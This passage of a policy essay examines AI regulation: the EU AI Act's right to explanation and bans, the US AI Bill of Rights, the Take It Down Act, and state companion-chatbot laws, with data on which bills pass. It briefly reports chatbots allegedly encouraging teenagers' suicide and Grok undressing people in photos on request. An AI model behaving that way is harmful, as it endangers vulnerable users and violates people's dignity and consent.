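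### A right to know why

People who object to being judged by a machine got a procedural right. Article 86 gives anyone a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision about them on a high-risk system's output. Dignity is one argument for this right, because giving people reasons treats them as able to understand those reasons and answer back.

*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part that AI played in a decision about them and the main elements of that decision. The organisation must provide these if the decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit and welfare, except for critical infrastructure. EU or national law can make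 other exceptions.

A rejected job applicant might learn that software ranked her 212th of 300, that the recruiter interviewed the top 20, and that a gap in her employment counted against her. She could use this to complain or sue, but she would not be entitled to an interview or to have a person look at her application again.

The 2021 draft contained no such right. Parliament's version would have given people the data the system had used about them, and would have covered harm to their social and economic well-being. Negotiators dropped both provisions in the final negotiations. Someone told that her income was too low may want to know which figure the software used, though she can request her personal data separately under data protection law.

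EU data protection law already gave people a right to an explanation of decisions made solely by a computer, and Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. In February 2025 the Court of Justice applied the older right to the case of an Austrian customer who had been refused a phone contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that she had a right to an understandable explanation of which personal data the company had used and how, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. Article 86 also covers decisions in which a person took part, such as the recruiter's, so an organisation can't avoid explaining a decision just by having an employee click "confirm".

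This procedural duty has reasonably good coverage on paper, but the Act sets no deadline for the answer and no specific EU fine for refusing one. Although Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026, it depends on the high-risk rules that start in December 2027, so it is doubtful whether anyone can use it before then. Organisations can already prepare with Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), a guide to answering these requests commissioned by Austria's social affairs ministry.

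### Narrowing a ban after it has passed

The bans took effect on 2 February 2025. Two days later the European Commission published its interpretation of them, *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025), having consulted the public in late 2024. The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, analysed the 383 responses in *Analysis of EU AI Office stakeholder consultations* (2025). Industry organisations and companies that provide or use AI sent 47.2% of them, while citizens sent 5.74% (22 people). CEPS warns that the responses may not fully represent the people AI affects most.

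Most respondents who answered in detail asked for clearer definitions. On emotion recognition, 155 wanted to know what counts as inferring an emotion and 143 wanted clearer medical and safety exceptions, while 45 saw nothing to clarify. The requests for clarity had different aims. Banks and payment companies wanted explicit permission to keep profiling customers for fraud. CAIDP, a group that campaigns on AI policy, wanted the guidelines to state that the bans cover private companies. Others warned that the safety exception could become an excuse to monitor workers continuously.

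Respondents also named systems that they thought were already illegal, and some were wrong. One cited example of emotion recognition was iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded experiment in detecting lies at borders, but the final ban on emotion recognition does not cover travellers. Others cited the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as a case of social scoring. In that scandal, software helped to select families for fraud checks, and many were falsely accused.

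The guidelines settled some of these questions narrowly. They apply the workplace ban to workers' emotions and not to customers', as Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains. A call centre may use software to detect anger in a caller's voice, but not in an employee's. *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025), a note by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, adds that billboards may adapt to the mood of passers-by. The guidelines also limit the ban to emotions inferred from biometric data, so it does not cover an employer who uses software to look for discontent in staff emails, although the wording of this ban in Article 5 does not mention biometric data.

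Leaving out customers is arguably just a fair reading of the word "workplace", but limiting the ban to biometric data is a choice. The guidelines did read the workplace ban broadly in one respect, by extending it to job applicants. The CEPS report describes what respondents asked for but not which requests officials accepted, so nobody can tell from it whether the weight of industry replies made the difference. The guidelines don't bind courts, which could read the bans more widely or more narrowly.

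Courts and regulators have had few chances so far to apply the bans. A year after the bans took effect, no authority had announced any enforcement, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* (2026). That report treats the bans as enforceable from August 2025, when the Act's rules on penalties began, while the Commission uses August 2026, when authorities got their powers to investigate. Most governments that took part in the Commission's first yearly review of the bans saw no need to change the list, mainly because nobody had experience using it, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). One suggested adding AI systems designed to spread malware, but the Commission thought other laws probably covered that.

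### The American Bill of Rights that gave nobody any rights

The United States Constitution has no equivalent of Article 1 of the Charter, and American officials treated the same worries mostly as questions of privacy and civil rights. In October 2021 President Biden's Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for comments on how governments and companies use biometric technology. Stewart, Mullins and Greitens (2025) analysed the 130 responses in *Narratives in the nascent policy subsystem of AI biometrics*. Nonprofit groups sent 44, academics 29, companies 27 and private citizens 13. About two-thirds mentioned face recognition.

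The researchers judged that 69% of the comments favoured a larger central role for government in regulation. This category included measures from public education to outright bans, so the figure does not show 69% support for a ban. Citizens used the least analytical language, and only state and local governments wrote shorter comments. Citizens also used far more negative words than companies and trade associations did.

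In October 2022 the office published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which set out five protections covering safe systems, discrimination, data privacy, explanations, and the option of a human alternative where appropriate. The EU had dropped that last option from its own draft. The Blueprint also opposed continuous surveillance at work, in education and in housing where it was likely to limit people's rights or opportunities. But it was a white paper that described itself as neither binding nor government policy, so on the strength scale these protections were only named in a strategy.

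Stewart and colleagues write that the comments helped to shape the Blueprint and resulted in President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023. The link to the order is weaker than they suggest, because ChatGPT came out in between and gave the White House many other reasons to act. The order did lead to firmer rules for federal agencies. In March 2024 the White House budget office told them to test AI that affects people's rights and, in many cases, to notify people when it had counted against them.

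President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. The budget office replaced the instructions that April but kept some of their requirements. Agencies that use "high-impact" AI must still assess its effects and offer people a human review or an appeal where appropriate. These procedural duties survived under a president who had campaigned against the order they came from. They apply only to the federal government, and the White House can withdraw them at any time.

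The strongest American protection against biometric surveillance is a 2008 Illinois law that requires companies to get written consent before they collect someone's fingerprints or face scan, and lets people sue for at least $1,000 if they don't. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle one such case, over software that suggested names for the faces in users' photographs. The law exempts state and local government, including the police, whereas the EU's ban on live face recognition applies to police but not to private companies.

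## Why did harms to children and fake intimate images become law so fast?

The EU took about three years to agree on its first eight bans under the AI Act, but only roughly half a year to add two more, on AI tools that undress people in photographs and on tools that make child sexual abuse material. American legislators have done little about automation or police cameras, but they acted nearly as quickly as the EU did with its two new bans on fake intimate images and on *companion chatbots*, programs that people use for ongoing personal conversation.

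### How long each law took

In October 2023, boys at schools in Texas and New Jersey used AI to make fake nude pictures of girls they knew. Two of the girls, Elliston Berry and Francesca Mani, both 14, later campaigned for a law. Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025.

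The Act makes it a federal crime to publish a real or computer-generated intimate image of an identifiable person without consent. Offenders face up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. Platforms must also let people report such images, and must remove them and any copies within 48 hours, according to a notice reprinted in Hays Post's *FTC* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duty, which began in May 2026. The FTC promptly sent warning letters to a dozen websites, Newsroom America reports.

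The chatbot laws followed two deaths. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. New York included a short law on companion chatbots in its budget in May 2025. In August the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his death, and in September his father and Garcia testified to a Senate subcommittee. Governor Newsom signed California's chatbot law, SB 243, a month later.

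By 1 July 2026, Babwah Brennen had counted companion-chatbot or similar laws in fourteen more states, six under Democratic control and eight under Republican control. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, count only twelve states in all, including New York and California. Both lists have six Democratic-run states from 2026, but the second has only four Republican-run ones, probably because Babwah Brennen also counts related laws in Republican states, such as those on mental health bots.

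In Europe the trigger was Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which in late 2025 was editing photographs to undress people when users asked. The Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act that November, but they did not address this. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a note by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, reports that the Council and Parliament each added a ban in March 2026. Parliament treated the ban as non-negotiable, according to The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps*. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. The same regulation postponed most of the duties for high-risk AI systems, which the Commission had drafted in 2021.

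How quickly these laws seem to have passed depends on when we start counting. In 2016, Jackie Speier, a Democratic member of the House, introduced a federal bill against sharing intimate images without consent, but it failed. The Take It Down Act covers real photographs as well as fakes, so alarm about AI helped to pass protections that Speier had proposed nine years earlier.

### What California asks of a companion chatbot

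SB 243 applies to chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. It exempts customer service bots, most video game characters and simple voice assistants. The table lists its main clauses as Newsom signed them in 2025.

| Subject | What the company must do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Tell users clearly that they are talking to AI | Only if a reasonable person could be misled |
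| Suicide and self-harm | Keep and publish a protocol to prevent harmful content, and refer users at risk to crisis services | The company writes the protocol |
| Breaks | Remind minors at least every three hours to take a break, and that the chatbot is not human | Only if the company knows the user is a minor |
| Sexual content | Take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from showing minors sexually explicit images or urging them into sexual conduct | Only if the company knows the user is a minor |
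| Warning | State that companion chatbots may not suit some minors | None |
| Reporting | From July 2027, tell the state's suicide prevention office each year how many crisis referrals it made and what its protocols are | No data that identifies users |
| Lawsuits | Pay $1,000 per violation, or actual damages if higher, to people who sue successfully | They must have suffered an injury |

On the strength scale, these are procedural duties, apart from the reporting clause. The suicide clause comes closest to a hard limit, because a company without a protocol may not run the chatbot. Tobey and colleagues find that such protocols are usually a precondition for offering a companion chatbot in the other eleven states too. But SB 243 doesn't stop a company from offering a companion chatbot to a ten-year-old, and a company that never asks for a user's age will seldom know that the user is ten.

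### Which bills pass

If legislators simply found these subjects easier, bills on them should pass more often than other AI bills. Several groups count state AI bills, and their results conflict. The table shows how many bills each group counted and how many passed. The University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* (2026) lists the leading states for each theme, not totals, so its figures here are sums over those states and are minimums.

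| Tracker and theme | Period | Bills | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings, all AI | To 27 June 2025 | 260 | 22 |
| Brookings, intimate images and child abuse material | To 27 June 2025 | 53 | 0 |
| University of Florida, biometrics and deepfakes | 2025 | 64 | At least 18 (28%) |
| University of Florida, child safety | 2025 | 72 | At least 17 (24%) |
| University of Florida, transparency and labelling | 2025 | 91 | At least 14 (15%) |
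| University of Florida, governments' own use of AI | 2025 | 223 | At least 25 (11%) |
| University of Florida, consumer protection | 2025 | 113 | At least 10 (9%) |
| Babwah Brennen, companion chatbots | To 1 July 2026 | Over 100 | 14 |

According to Brookings, intimate images drew more bills than any other theme it listed, but none had become law. The Florida count lists fourteen states with at least one new law on biometrics or deepfakes. Timing explains part of the gap, since governors sign many bills in the summer, and some of the laws in the Florida count may concern fingerprints or face scans rather than deepfakes. But I would put little weight on Brookings's finding that no bills on intimate images had become law, because it seems to have missed many laws. It found 22 AI measures passed by 27 June 2025, while Babwah Brennen's centre at New York University counted 121 AI laws by 1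 July.

The same Brookings team later extended its count to 386 bills, up to 20 October 2025. Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, report that bills on responsible governance passed most often (44 of 114, or 38.6%) and bills protecting individuals least often. They suspect that governance bills meet little ideological resistance because they mostly set up ordinary structures for running government. They also assumed that bills on sexual exploitation would have near-unanimous support, but gave no separate pass rate for them.

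Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) tracked 210 bills likely to affect private companies, of which 20 passed. It excluded changes to criminal law, which many states use to deal with fake intimate images.

The number of states that passed chatbot laws is a better sign of speed than the share of bills that passed, because a popular subject attracts several bills in each state and a state needs to pass only one. Fourteen laws out of more than 100 bills is a fairly ordinary pass rate of under 14%, or 11% against the nearly 126 bills in Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). But the tracker found chatbot bills in 37 states, so roughly speaking, more than a third of the states that considered the subject legislated within months.

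### Is it because of the victims?

Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, who worked on the Florida count, conclude in *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later* (2026) that states first govern their own use of AI and then regulate where harms are easy to see and laws are easy to enforce. In Texas, for example, five of the 19 bills passed dealt with child safety, biometrics and deepfakes, often with criminal penalties for what they call "legible harms". This is plausible, but they infer it from the topics of the bills, and several other explanations would fit the same list.

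The most popular explanation is that people care more about a victim they can name than about many strangers. In a 2007 experiment by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic, people gave about twice as much to charity after reading about one hungry girl in Mali as after reading statistics on hunger. Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the experiment with more people in 2023 and found no such effect, so the evidence for it is weaker than its fame suggests.

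Named victims may also help a bill because their families can provide evidence. A family that sues brings a legislator the chat logs, the company's name and the order of events. These give the bill a defined harm and a responsible party, which most worries about AI lack. A worker who was never hired because of software, for example, has no such records. The Future of Privacy Forum links the chatbot laws of 2025 to court cases and to incidents in which chatbots allegedly encouraged suicide among young people.

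But having victims isn't enough to get a law passed. Robert Williams, wrongly arrested after a false face match, testified to Congress in 2021, and no federal limit on police face recognition followed. Sometimes a famous person also becomes a victim only after lawmakers have backed a ban. Euronews (2026) says politicians championed the EU ban partly in response to fake intimate images of Giorgia Meloni, the Italian prime minister, which circulated in early May 2026. But Parliament and the Council had both adopted the ban as their position in March.

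Having a known wrongdoer also helps a concern become law quickly, though people disagree about who the wrongdoer is. When Grok's images caused an outcry, Musk said that users who made illegal content would suffer consequences. Techdirt reports that police have since arrested several users, other people are suing xAI, and xAI has sued a user. The Take It Down Act mainly holds whoever publishes the image responsible, while EU law also holds the company that supplies the tool responsible under certain conditions.

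Both parties support these laws, but they often act separately. Babwah Brennen found that 31% of the AI laws enacted in 2026 had sponsors from both parties, compared with 32% the year before. Republicans and Democrats were mostly passing similar laws in different states. President Trump's order against state AI laws had said a federal override should exempt child safety, which made the subject a safer choice for legislators who feared being sued by the federal government.

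### Bills that had the same advantages and stalled

The Kids Online Safety Act is a good test, although it concerns social media and not specifically AI. Bereaved parents campaigned for it, and a former Facebook employee had released internal research on harm to teenagers. The Senate approved it by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it before that Congress ended. More than two years later, Meta agreed to a $17 billion settlement over claims that it knowingly hooked children. By then roughly half the states had child safety laws, but Congress was still under pressure to act, as the title of Davy (2026) indicates: *Meta's $17B Child Safety Deal Puts Heat On Congress To Act*.

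California's legislature passed two bills, SB 243 and AB 1064, in the same year and with the same deaths in mind. Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064 on the same day. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or cause certain other harms. Newsom objected that this might amount to banning such products for minors altogether.

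| Measure | Named victims | Law to build on | Opposition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act | Berry, Mani | Nearly every state punished sharing real intimate images | Digital rights groups, while Meta and Snap supported it | Law in 11 months |
| EU ban on undressing tools | Many people in Grok's images | The AI Act's list of bans | Little in public | Law about four months after the Council and Parliament took it up |
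| SB 243, California | Setzer, Raine | A narrow 2018 law on undisclosed bots | Some industry groups | Law in under nine months |
| AB 1064, California | Setzer, Raine | The same | Strong industry lobbying | Vetoed |
| Kids Online Safety Act | Several children whose parents testified | A 1998 law on children's data | Much of the industry, and civil liberties groups | Stalled in the House |

These five measures suggest that victims and cross-party sympathy get a bill noticed, but that the burden on companies does more to decide whether it passes. Both stalled bills would have held companies responsible for the design of their products. The Take It Down Act requires large platforms to do something close to what they already did with reported images. Existing law helps but isn't essential, since California passed its companion chatbot law with almost no earlier law on the subject. Five measures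 can't establish a cause, and I chose these partly because they contrast.

Connecticut's 2026 law forbids companies to offer minors a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the bot is capable of certain harmful interactions, which is close to the test that Newsom rejected in his veto. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119, as part of a package that also restricts chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). So a concern with visible victims can recover from a veto within a year, which protection from automation has not yet done.

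### Objections to the laws

Civil liberties groups worry most about speech. The criminal part of the Take It Down Act does not apply to images that are a matter of public concern, but the duty to remove images has no such exception. A request takes little effort. Playboy's form, *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)*, requires a signature, the location of the image, a short good-faith statement that it appeared without consent, and contact details. The Act also protects a platform that removes a lawful image in good faith, so a moderator who has 48 hours to handle a doubtful request has a strong reason to delete the image. In March 2025, President Trump told Congress that he would use the bill for himself too.

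Congress gave people whose lawful posts are removed under the Act no way to contest the decision. Supporters can reply that victims need speed more than procedure, because a fake nude picture that stays up for two weeks while lawyers argue has done most of its damage. That is a good answer for the images the Act was written for, but it doesn't explain why Congress left out an appeal for lawful posts.

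Minnesota went further and banned "nudification" technology itself. xAI sued in July 2026 to block the law. Mike Masnick of Techdirt, who dislikes both the apps and Musk, called the law "ridiculously overbroad" and pretty clearly unconstitutional. The EU's drafters tried to avoid this problem. In the recitals, they defend their ban as closely tailored because it covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people and asks suppliers of general tools for "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. American courts would probably be harder to satisfy, because the First Amendment protects speech more strongly than European law does.

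A company can give children special protection only if it knows which users are children, which means checking adults' ages as well. Most of the state laws avoid this by imposing duties towards minors only once a company knows, or should know, that a user is a child. Colorado and Georgia require companies to make commercially reasonable efforts to estimate age, though Georgia does so only where the risk of sexually explicit content justifies it. Republican-backed bills have tended to include stricter age checks and more parental control.

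SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, requires companies to either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). A company can therefore avoid age checks by treating all users as minors. New York's second law, which Governor Hochul signed in October 2026, bans companies from offering minors chatbots with any of twelve kinds of unsafe feature. *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse) reports that providers must offer more than one way to check age, including one without government identification, and delete the age data afterwards. These rules reduce the loss of privacy if companies actually delete the data.

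Enforcement is the most obvious weakness of the image laws. *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) describes research for Green members of the European Parliament, which found that nine of the ten leading undressing sites were still online on the day the EU ban began to apply. The other, governed by Estonian law, seemed to have gone. The ten sites had drawn over 38 million visits in October, more than six million of them from the EU.

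The EU ban has applied for only one day, so it is too soon to judge it. Regulators may be unable to reach the sites' operators, but they can reach the services where people find them, and the Commission has asked Google, Apple and Meta what they are doing to keep such apps off their services. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, people can also enforce the ban directly in court, as well as complain to the authorities. In the United States, the FTC has an online form for reporting platforms that miss the 48-hour limit (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026).

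### What these concerns lost

Even the laws that passed quickly are narrower than the concerns behind them. Early drafts of California's SB 243 would have restricted features that reward users at unpredictable intervals to keep them talking, and would have required outside audits, but the final law included neither provision. Most later state laws restored part of what California dropped by requiring reasonable measures against designs that maximise engagement or emotional dependence among minors.

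More surprisingly, the EU ban would still allow most of the pictures of people put in bikinis without their consent, which were largely what made Grok notorious. According to the recitals, the ban does not affect realistic, partially nude images that neither reveal intimate parts nor depict sexual activity. It also covers a general image generator only if prohibited output is foreseeable and reproducible and the supplier lacks adequate safeguards, so a company that tries reasonably hard to prevent such output and fails may have broken no rule. This spares ordinary image software but does not help a woman it has been used to undress.

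Under the Take It Down Act, which became US law in 2025, a girl whose classmate posts a fake nude picture of her can have it removed within two days and may see him prosecuted. But the Act does not let her sue him, the platform or the company that made the app for damages. The DEFIANCE Act would have let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who made or knowingly shared them. The Senate passed it without objection in July 2024, but it lapsed because the House did not vote on it.
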